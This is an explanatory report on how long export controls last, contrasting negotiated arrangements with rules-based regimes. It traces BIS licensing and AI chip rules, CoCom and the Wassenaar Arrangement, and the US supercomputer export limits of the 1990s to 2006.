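# How long negotiated export control arrangements last compared with rules-based regimes

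## How export controls work and what it means for one to last

Export controls are government restrictions on the sale or transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign buyers. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as sensors, radar parts and fast computer chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the dual-use controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, still apply to American items after they leave the country, so a firm in Singapore that resells an American chip to a Chinese buyer may need BIS's permission, as the original seller did.

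Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime export control law in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Allied governments coordinated their own control lists through a committee called CoCom and later through the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Congress gave its early export control laws expiry dates and, from the 1970s on, often let them lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force for nearly 24 years, from 1994 until ECRA, apart from one ten-month renewal. ECRA has no expiry date.

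BIS now uses this system to control advanced computing chips in two ways. It publishes rules that apply to everyone, and it uses individual licences to carry out deals the government has made with a particular company or another government. Which kind of control lasts longer matters to chip makers, data centre investors and anyone who relies on the controls staying in place. It depends on who can change a control, how quickly, and what would stop them.

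### The parts of the system

An exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of items. Every entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control, such as national security. Advanced AI chips come under number 3A090, which BIS defines chiefly by total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power.

An export licence is a government permit for a named exporter to send a controlled item to a named recipient. Whether a listed item needs one depends on where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it. The chip controls use all three tests. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to send them anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under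 a US arms embargo. A rule of November 2026 added five countries and a test of use. Exporters now also need a licence to supply any data centre that gives such companies remote access to more than 12 million TPP of computing. Unlisted items can need a licence too, for instance when the buyer plans to use them for military purposes.

BIS publishes a review policy for each licence requirement, which sets the standard for judging applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is an exceptional reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its own facts, with no presumption either way. The policy also affects how many applications BIS receives, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. When BIS moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, it estimated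 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it would receive about 100 more applications a year.

A licence exception lets an exporter ship without a licence if the transaction meets published conditions. The exception for low-risk destinations, mostly allies, requires little more than paperwork and a signed statement from the recipient. Others work more like a licence. In 2023 BIS created one for chips that fell just below its new performance limits. To use it for China, exporters had to notify BIS and submit the chip's total processing performance and data sheet, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023).

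The Entity List restricts exports by recipient instead of by item. It names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and BIS has published it since 1997. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities*, officials may add an organisation when they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it acts, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy, which gives them considerable discretion. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed organisation unless its entry allows them. BIS reviews licence applications under both the organisation's review policy and the item's, and refuses them if either requires denial, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List* page.

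BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it what trade lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect when BIS informs the company of a risk. An official can do this orally but must follow up in writing within two working days. The letters are private. The law firm Miller & Chevalier thinks BIS has used them to stop buyers from stockpiling AI chips while it drafted a new policy, and BIS did write to chip companies shortly before its October 2022 rule. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported one lawyer's complaint that the letters cover items not on the control list and bind one firm while its competitor remains free to sell.

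### A chip order from application to shipment

Suppose a Californian chip maker has an order for 1,000 AI chips from a cloud company in Shenzhen. The chip falls under 3A090 and needs a licence for export to China, so the maker looks for an exception, finds none that fits, and confirms that the buyer is not on the Entity List. The chip's performance is below the ceiling for case-by-case review. The maker attaches the certificates required for that review, including those on American supply and the buyer's security, and files the application electronically.

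*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the licensing part of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, sets the timetable. Once BIS registers an application, it has nine days to ask for more information, approve, announce that it intends to refuse, or refer the file to other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial with reasons, and one that doesn't respond counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee, whom the Secretary of Commerce picks, decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the President. BIS must settle the application or send it to the President within 90 days of registering it, but the President has no deadline.

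Much of BIS's discretion comes from the time that is left out of its time limit. Time does not count while BIS waits for the applicant's answers or negotiates conditions, and it need not count while officials check the buyer or seek assurances from the buyer's government. If the Chinese authorities block a check on the Shenzhen company, BIS can hold that against the application. To refuse an application, BIS first sends a letter giving its reasons, as far as national security permits. The maker has 20 days to answer. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the maker then has another 45 days to appeal.

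A BIS licence names the chips, the buyer and the use, caps the quantity and the dollar value, and generally runs for four years. BIS can still revise, suspend or revoke it without notice, stop the shipment at any stage, and order cargo already at sea to be unloaded or returned. Even chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation under the November 2026 rule if the operator starts using them for restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

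Actual processing times have drifted far from this timetable. In fiscal year 2023 BIS took 38 days on average and refused 2 per cent of 37,943 applications, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). In August 2025 one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. A year later WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) reported waits of more than a year. Three current or former BIS employees blamed the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler. They said he screened every application personally for fear of a wrong decision.

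Two surveys support this. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 firms for the US-China Business Council, and CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* drew on 31 technology exporters. Both samples are small and came through business groups that want faster licensing, so they may exaggerate the problem, but they are consistent with the employees' accounts. The Commerce Department responded that it would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raise grave security questions. Whatever the reason, BIS changed what exporters could ship without amending the licensing timetable.

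### Why a published rule can change overnight

Most American agencies cannot change a rule quickly because they must publish a draft, take public comments, respond to them and wait before the rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. ECRA exempts BIS's work under the act from the general requirements on rulemaking and court review, with two exceptions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Before any amendment to the regulations, the President must notify one Senate committee and one House committee and explain the change, but the section gives the committees no vote. The Export Administration Act of 1979 already included an exemption from court review, and the National Academies noted that the act was the only major export control law with one.

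BIS released its rule on data centres on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, although the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. In the same document BIS reinterpreted an older control on chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS said the control had always covered purchases on behalf of such companies as well as shipments to them, and it advised firms in violation to report themselves. The wording of the control did not change, but exporters who had read it narrowly could lawfully do less than they had thought.

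Courts offer little protection against any of this. Changji Esquel, which has a spinning mill in Xinjiang, sued after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over forced labour, which the company disputes. It argued that the section of ECRA on the list mentions weapons and terrorism but not human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit found that a catch-all clause elsewhere in the act gave BIS enough power, and refused an injunction. Since ECRA bars ordinary judicial review, the company had to show that BIS had plainly broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, a kind of claim the judges considered unlikely to succeed. They also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support such a claim. On that reasoning, a chip maker that relied on a published review policy and got a refusal at odds with it would have very little basis to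 sue. Moloney (2025), in a law review comment, lists limited court review among the Entity List's faults, along with delay and a lack of transparency.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also leave a rule in place but not enforce it. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued that January, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, cannot force BIS to enforce a rule, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) observed.

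A rule is therefore not guaranteed to last, but publication gives it some protection. To end a rule formally, officials have to draft a new text, get it cleared, notify Congress and set a date for the change, whereas they can end a run of licence approvals by not processing new applications.

### Negotiated arrangements and rules-based regimes

A rules-based regime is a set of controls whose published criteria apply equally to every exporter and recipient who meets them. The 12-million-TPP threshold for data centres is rules-based because it applies to any exporter and any data centre. A negotiated arrangement is access or restraint that a government agrees with a particular company or another government, usually in exchange for something. For example, a government might grant licences in return for a payment or a promise to guard the chips. An "is informed" letter is neither, because it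 binds one company but BIS imposes it without negotiating.

Negotiated and rules-based controls often mix. In November 2025, soon after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended for a year a rule that had extended its controls on certain listed organisations to their affiliates. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) has the form of any other published rule and applies to every exporter, but it carried out a concession between two governments. General rules can also leave room for individual decisions. The data-centre rule sets one threshold for the whole world but leaves applications to case-by-case review, so two exporters with near-identical orders may get different answers. The same rule requires a licence for chips bound for the United Arab Emirates but exempts transactions that involve only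 organisations on a preapproved list. The H200 rule is general in form, but BIS's summary describes its scope by the name of one company's product.

Legal form is therefore a poor guide to whether a control is negotiated or rules-based. A better test is whether the control would end if the bargain behind it collapsed. If it would, it is a negotiated arrangement, even if it is set out at length in the Federal Register (the government's official journal). By that test, the affiliates suspension is negotiated and the data-centre rule is rules-based, though the rule leaves officials a lot of discretion.

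### Three measures of durability

An arrangement's durability, or how long it lasts, can be measured in three ways: how long its legal text stands before someone amends or withdraws it, how long exporters can actually get permission under it, and how long the trade continues.

Suppose that in January 2030 Washington agrees to let American firms sell AI chips to an imaginary country, Norland, and BIS publishes a rule that replaces presumption of denial with case-by-case review. BIS begins issuing licences, and the first chips arrive at the start of April. At the start of June Norland's government tells its companies to buy domestic chips, and the orders stop. In September, after a dispute over fishing rights, BIS suspends the licences it has issued and stops deciding new applications. The rule stays unchanged until January 2033, when a new administration repeals it. Judged by the Federal Register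 alone, the arrangement would look durable because the rule's text lasted three years, but the permission lasted only eight months and the trade two months.

Permission to export can come before any goods move. Nvidia announced in July 2025 that the US government had assured it of licences to sell its H20 chip to China, and officials confirmed that sales could go ahead, but Malay Mail reported at the start of August that BIS had issued none. Smuggled goods may also keep moving long after permission has ended. For an arrangement that restricts exports rather than permitting them, the date to record is when the goods begin to flow again.

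Some of these dates are much easier to find than others. The Federal Register shows to the day how long a text was in force. Letters to single companies are private, and nobody announces when officials stop deciding applications, so researchers often have to infer the end of a permission from company statements or trade figures. These can mislead, as in Norland, where trade had stopped three months before BIS acted.

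## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement, 1949 to today

Through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), the United States and its allies agreed what not to sell to the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950, met in Paris and closed on 31 March 1994. Its members kept the same basic procedure for those 44 years, but they repeatedly renegotiated which goods to control, how strictly to treat China and how many exemptions to allow.

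### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members never signed a treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment doubted that they had ever put an agreement in writing. The United States, Britain and France worked out the framework in secret talks with other European governments, finishing in November 1949. Members agreed to follow licensing rules that the whole group had accepted, and each government applied them through its own law. Seven countries took part at first. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, counts 17 by the end of the 1980s, including Japan, West Germany and Australia.

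CoCom could not punish its members, but in the early years American aid gave them a reason to comply. The United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in 1949, when Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. A US law, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states. No president ever carried out the threat, partly because he could justify continuing the aid if CoCom had approved the sale as an exception. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet the members stayed for almost four more decades. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that the committee was useful for keeping strategic technology from communist countries. They also thought that a formal organisation would probably collapse, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly and the French would not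 acknowledge it.

The committee kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mostly about the industrial goods. They embargoed some, set quantity limits on others, and for the rest only required the exporting country to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale. They reviewed the lists every few years. One estimate, pieced together from published national lists and interviews, puts the embargo list at 86 items in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 in July 1958. From 1965 to 1976 it stayed between 149 and 161. By then, according to a 1978 US government statement, most changes only updated the technical descriptions as products improved.

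An embargoed item could still go to a communist buyer if CoCom granted an exception, a one-time permission for a particular sale. The exporter's government sent the request to Paris, where delegates met weekly, and a single objection could block it. Governments said little about this at the time. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that the details were confidential, as Hansard's *Exports to Soviet Bloc* records. The Office of Technology Assessment later obtained figures for the 1970s:

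| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or pending | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 | $185 million |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 137 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 220 | $214 million |

Over the four years CoCom refused about 2 per cent of requests, the same share that BIS refused in fiscal year 2023. The rate makes CoCom look more lenient than it was, because governments often kept their most awkward cases away from the committee. Still, the value of approved exceptions had grown from only $11 million in 1967. American firms led the world in computers, which dominated the requests, and accounted for just over 40 per cent of all cases. The American delegation was also the strictest, and objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977.

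It was also the slowest. CoCom's procedures called for a decision 18 days after a request, with extensions, but several departments reviewed American requests and objections. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) examined 76 cases from 1977 and found that some of the US officials involved did not know the deadlines existed.

A member could also declare a national interest and ship over the committee's objection. A State Department official estimated that this happened about 12 times in 30 years. More often governments went around CoCom. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it dealt directly with other governments at the highest level. In 1962 Washington wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, and it went through NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel their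 contracts, but Britain ignored the embargo. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year.

### The China differential

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, and agreed to embargo more goods for China than for the Soviet bloc. Officials called the gap the "China differential". From 1954, Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed for looser rules, according to an American policy paper in the CIA archive. Those four, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected to the differential in principle.

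Before the members changed the rule, they weakened it by making exceptions. A British minister explained in Hansard's *Trade with Russia and China* (1957) that Britain had used the exceptions procedure to sell China goods that it could already sell to the Soviet bloc without restriction. The United States treated its consent to such sales as something to bargain with. Another American paper, the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*, describes a Japanese request to sell China wooden fishing boats. The secretary of state was authorized to offer American support for the request when doing so would gain the United States the most.

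At the end of May 1957 Britain stopped waiting for agreement, and within days a minister told Parliament that it would license for China everything it did not control for the Soviet bloc (Hansard, 1957). Nobody in CoCom could overrule a British licence, and the members ended the stricter controls on China that year. The American paper on the fishing boats had forecast that ending them would raise Western exports only very slightly.

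The China differential, which needed allied agreement, lasted about five years from the founding of ChinCom in 1952. The United States needed no such agreement for its own total embargo on China, which lasted about two decades, until 1971.

### Easing and refusal, 1969 to 1989

In 1969 CoCom's members introduced a smaller differential to hinder China's nuclear weapons programme. According to Gong, they simplified licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China. By March 1975 they had dropped the distinction for all of these items except computers.

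Computer sales depended on the terms each seller could negotiate. In 1975 the American firm Burroughs asked to sell China a large computer. Washington refused because it judged the machine too sophisticated, and China would not accept the inspections that might have made the sale possible. In May 1975 the French subsidiary of Control Data Corporation, another American company, applied for US approval to sell China an equally advanced computer, the Cyber 172, to process seismic data in the search for offshore oil. The French government pressed for an answer. Washington proposed conditions that the Chinese buyer would not accept, so the company offered to station a technician at the site for 18 months. In October 1976, 17 months after the application, the United States approved the sale and withdrew its objection in CoCom. The computer reached China almost three years later, in September 1979.

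By 1979 Washington was settling some of these cases outside the committee. That February the State Department approved a policy under which allies would raise sensitive sales to China directly with the United States and avoid discussing any special arrangement for China in CoCom or NATO.

In March 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States proposed that CoCom judge requests for China more favourably than requests for the Soviet Union. The members soon agreed to this "China tilt". Computers made up 22 per cent of the export licences that the United States processed for China in 1979 and 41 per cent two years later. Washington also adopted a policy of refusing exceptions for the Soviet Union. Neither change needed a new list of controlled goods. Under the unanimity rule, one government could block all exceptions for a country by objecting to every request.

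The members eased the controls on China again in 1985, when they let national governments approve many sales without first submitting them to CoCom in Paris. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States and its allies suspended further easing.

### What the Wassenaar Arrangement kept and dropped

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc broke up. Its members wanted Russia and the former communist states of Eastern Europe as partners in controlling arms sales elsewhere, but could hardly admit them to a committee that existed to embargo them. They closed CoCom in March 1994, before a successor was ready. Because the restrictions had always been national law, many stayed in force until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced them in 1996. The arrangement had 33 founding states, including Russia, and now has 42 members, according to Molnár (2026),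 in *General Debate Statement*.

Wassenaar's founders kept much of CoCom. The arrangement has common lists of arms and dual-use goods and no treaty, and each government still issues its own licences. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that members make decisions by consensus and must maintain national control systems like those of the CoCom countries. The founders dropped the common enemy and the veto over one another's exports, so each member now decides for itself whether to sell a listed item. French officials had wanted something very similar in 1979, when they told the Office of Technology Assessment that they would prefer general guidelines with no discussion of individual cases.

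A member can block a change to Wassenaar's common list, but it cannot block another member's sales or its stricter national controls. Without CoCom's veto over members' exports, the United States set its own limits on computer exports in the 1990s and later had to negotiate directly with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools.

### Wassenaar in 2025 and 2026

The consensus rule has become the main obstacle to new controls since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that Russia had been vetoing additions to the control lists of Wassenaar and the missile and nuclear export regimes. Several major Wassenaar proposals have failed since 2022. The United States, long the leading member, has also become less involved. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its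 staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut their contact with foreign governments.

Members still update the older parts of the lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members changed entries on lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they thought no longer had military significance. It mentions no new controls on chips or quantum computers. The next plenary, which will mark the arrangement's 30th anniversary, is due in Vienna in December 2026.

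Governments that want such controls now adopt them without waiting for consensus. The EU had long based its dual-use list on the regimes' decisions, and its law allows the European Commission to add only items that member states have committed to control under those regimes or under treaties. In May 2025 the member states accepted commitments of their own on items blocked in Wassenaar, and the Commission used these to add quantum computers and very powerful chips to the list. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, which cites the Financial Times, this was the Commission's first step of this kind without international consensus since 2022.

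A second round of EU controls took effect on 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The EU already controlled chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. It now also controls data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their computing power is high enough for their area, and more of the equipment for making advanced chips. In a 2026 report, the European Commission describes the member states as having made their extra commitments "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The EU thus relies on Wassenaar membership as the legal basis for controls that Wassenaar as a whole has not adopted. Some member states go further individually. In July 2026 the Commission published the national lists of Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, which other EU states can use to impose their own licence requirements, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes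 compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

Some commentators question whether the regimes are still worth having and propose replacing them with new groupings. SIPRI argues that these proposals have gained little support and that the regimes still function. Its best evidence is that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing in the Wassenaar Arrangement before adopting them as national and EU controls. Many non-members also base their controls on the regimes' lists.

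The lack of a rival is weaker evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1979 that many members had little enthusiasm for CoCom but tolerated it because they feared the risks of losing it. A better test is whether members can still agree to tighten a list, and the regimes differ on this. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons and does not include Russia, recently extended its controls on automated DNA and RNA synthesisers to machines that build chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. The EU adopted this change in the same update as Wassenaar changes that mostly relaxed existing limits, such as those on industrial lasers.

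Governments no longer write new rules for advanced chips through Wassenaar, though it still sets the rules for many older industrial goods. Entries already on its lists are also hard to remove, because all 42 members must agree. The EU doesn't need consent from Russia or the United States to drop controls it added itself, and in November 2026 it removed the technology for developing quantum computers from one of its 2025 entries.

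China applied to join Wassenaar in the 2000s, but the application stalled over members' concerns about its proliferation record. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), the arrangement is seen in China as hostile and humiliating, and has spurred the country's drive for self-reliance in defence technology. SIPRI suggests reviewing the application in the hope of bringing China's export controls closer to the common lists. Membership would also give China, the main target of the recent chip controls, the same power Russia has to block new entries on those lists.

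## Limits on computer exports, 1990s to 2006

CoCom's members had often argued over computers one sale at a time. In the 1990s the United States relied increasingly on a published limit on computing speed, which any exporter could check. It repeatedly raised the limit for China and Russia, so the rule remained in force but kept a shrinking range of computers out of those countries.

### How the rule worked

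The rule measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated the figure from the machine's specifications, mainly the clock rate of its processors, without running any software on it. The General Accounting Office (GAO), in *Export Controls* (2000), objected that the figure left out how fast a machine fetched data from memory or moved it between processors. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives had found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

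*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), puts the limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. The United States negotiated the increase with Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers (Federal Register 1994).

In October 1995 President Clinton announced a looser system, which took effect in January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's (renamed BIS in 2002) *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted every country into four tiers. Tier 1 countries, such as Japan, Canada and most of Western Europe, could buy any computer. Tier 2, which included South Korea, Poland and South Africa, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and much of the Middle East. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, but armed forces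 and weapons programmes only up to 2,000. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, which the United States accused of supporting terrorism, could buy almost nothing.

Exporters now had to work out for themselves whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian or military. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) noted that this was especially hard in China, where sometimes only the US government had the information needed. The Commerce Department approved 395 computer licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences.

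### How fast the limit rose

The government expected its 1996 limits to last 18 to 24 months. They lasted more than three years, and then it announced five increases in two and a half years:

| Announced | Tier 3 civilian limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
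| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Over these 75 months, the military limit rose 95-fold, doubling about every 11 months on average. The civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months.

Commercial processors improved more slowly. The Intel 386, released in 1985, had a speed of about 6 MTOPS. The US government expected the fastest mass-market chip in autumn 2000 to reach 6,100 MTOPS, a thousandfold increase in 15 years, or one doubling every 18 months.

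The limit rose faster than chip speeds mainly because officials kept raising the number of processors in the machine they regarded as ordinary. In August 2000 they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000 MTOPS of the eight-processor computers they expected to be common early the next year. They based the limit of 190,000 MTOPS on servers with 32 processors. Between those two machines, the speed per processor rose from roughly 3,250 to 5,900 MTOPS, less than double, while the number of processors quadrupled.

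### Why officials raised it

The main argument was that a limit cannot hold once ordinary computers exceed it. Officials relied heavily on a Stanford University study, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, in setting the 1996 limits. The study estimated that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. It argued that two years after a model went on open sale, its maker might no longer know where the older machines had gone, and that tracking them would cost too much.

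By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. All computers in that range would have exceeded the 1996 limit for Chinese military buyers, and many would also have exceeded the limit for civilian buyers. The MTOPS formula also overstated the performance of cheap machines, because it counted simple operations that chip makers had added for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the overstatement of their scientific computing power at up to a factor of two.

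Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many small computers into a cluster, because each machine stayed below it. By 2000 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the Tier 3 limit was 28,000. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security." GAO concluded in 2000 that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines.

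Clusters were an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because its owners had to do by hand many tasks that a supercomputer maker's software would automate. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match a single high-performance machine. If so, the limit was still keeping something useful from China three months later, when the government more than doubled the limit.

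### Whether the increases were justified

GAO reviewed the increases repeatedly between 1998 and 2006 and faulted the government's justification each time. In 1998 it found that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable, and that nobody had assessed what China or Russia could do with them. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 or more. Tier 3 countries could not easily buy faster machines elsewhere, because American subsidiaries dominated the overseas market and Japan and Germany had similar controls. The Commerce Department replied that this test of foreign supply was a Cold War idea and made little sense in a global market.

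In its 2000 review, GAO counted 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report to Congress on the new limit had mentioned only 22 computer applications.

The most damaging review, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), examined the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The government had told Congress that ten named companies would be selling 32-processor servers built on Intel's Itanium chip in early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to. Commerce officials said they had not studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally. The government's review of the limit had begun with a letter from a coalition of computer makers, and industry representatives had told Defense officials that China was the important long-term market.

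GAO showed that officials had not done the analysis they owed Congress, but it did not show that a lower limit would have worked. Its findings on clusters in 2000 suggest that a lower limit would have restricted less than it appeared to. In 2002, however, officials were wrong about the market itself, and their mistake favoured the companies that had asked for the change.

### Congress's attempt to slow the loosening

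Two sales helped turn Congress against the 1996 rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems reportedly sold a computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The computer went back to the United States that November.

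That month Congress added controls to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. An exporter now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a Tier 3 country any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report on foreign supply, all potential military uses and the effect on national security. He could not remove China or Russia from the list of covered countries, because the act barred the removal of any nuclear-weapon state outside NATO.

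Under the notice rule, the government demanded a full licence application in more than 10 per cent of cases, according to a GAO finding cited by a speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Companies were exporting only about two affected computers a week, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, although Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam."

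The waiting period had much less effect, because it applied to the notice level and not directly to the licence limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) gives the dates for one round. The licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS on 13 October 2000, but the notice level had to stay at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. Between those dates, an exporter could send China a computer of 20,000 MTOPS without a licence if it gave notice and nobody objected. By the time the wait ended, the government had raised the licence limit again, to 85,000.

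Congress also weakened its own rule in October 2000 by cutting the wait to 60 days. On 20 March 2001 the notice level reached 85,000, the same as the licence limit. Any computer above the notice level then needed a licence, so exporters no longer had to give notice of the unlicensed sales that Congress had wanted to check. The notice rule had worked as Congress intended for about three years.

Once the two levels were equal, the wait did delay increases in the licence limit, but only briefly. The President announced the increase to 190,000 MTOPS on 2 January 2002, and it took effect 60 days later, on 3 March, under a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (2002).

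The act also required officials to inspect every computer above the notice level after delivery to a Tier 3 country. China agreed to such visits only in June 1998. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not easily how it was being used. In January 2002 a Commerce official told Congress that about 700 inspections were outstanding and that Chinese authorities had refused access to some advanced machines.

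Clinton recommended repealing the provisions as he left office, but in May 2003 the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207. In 2017 President Trump delegated the task of writing the reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The provisions are still in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, long after the notices they were meant to produce ended.

### The new formula of 2006

In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the previous December. It counts only high-precision additions and multiplications, in trillions per second (teraflops), and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. BIS thought vector machines were more valuable for national security work. BIS set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a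 vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary one above 2.5.

BIS chose this limit partly because Chinese clusters on a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers already offered comparable power. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export since the 2002 increase, with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them could go to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence or conditions. Defense officials said that listing every military use was impractical and that such computers became obsolete within three to six years.

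By then the government had kept the tiers and the speed limit for ten years, though it merged Tiers 1 and 2 in 2001. Tier 3 buyers still needed licences for the fastest machines, but very little trade came under this requirement. American companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, while all licence applications for computer goods, software and technology to China in fiscal year 2004 were worth $35 million.

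The government raised the limits because of its own reviews and pressure from computer makers, not as part of a bargain with China or Russia. Neither country could therefore lose its wider access by breaking a promise, as it could under a negotiated arrangement.

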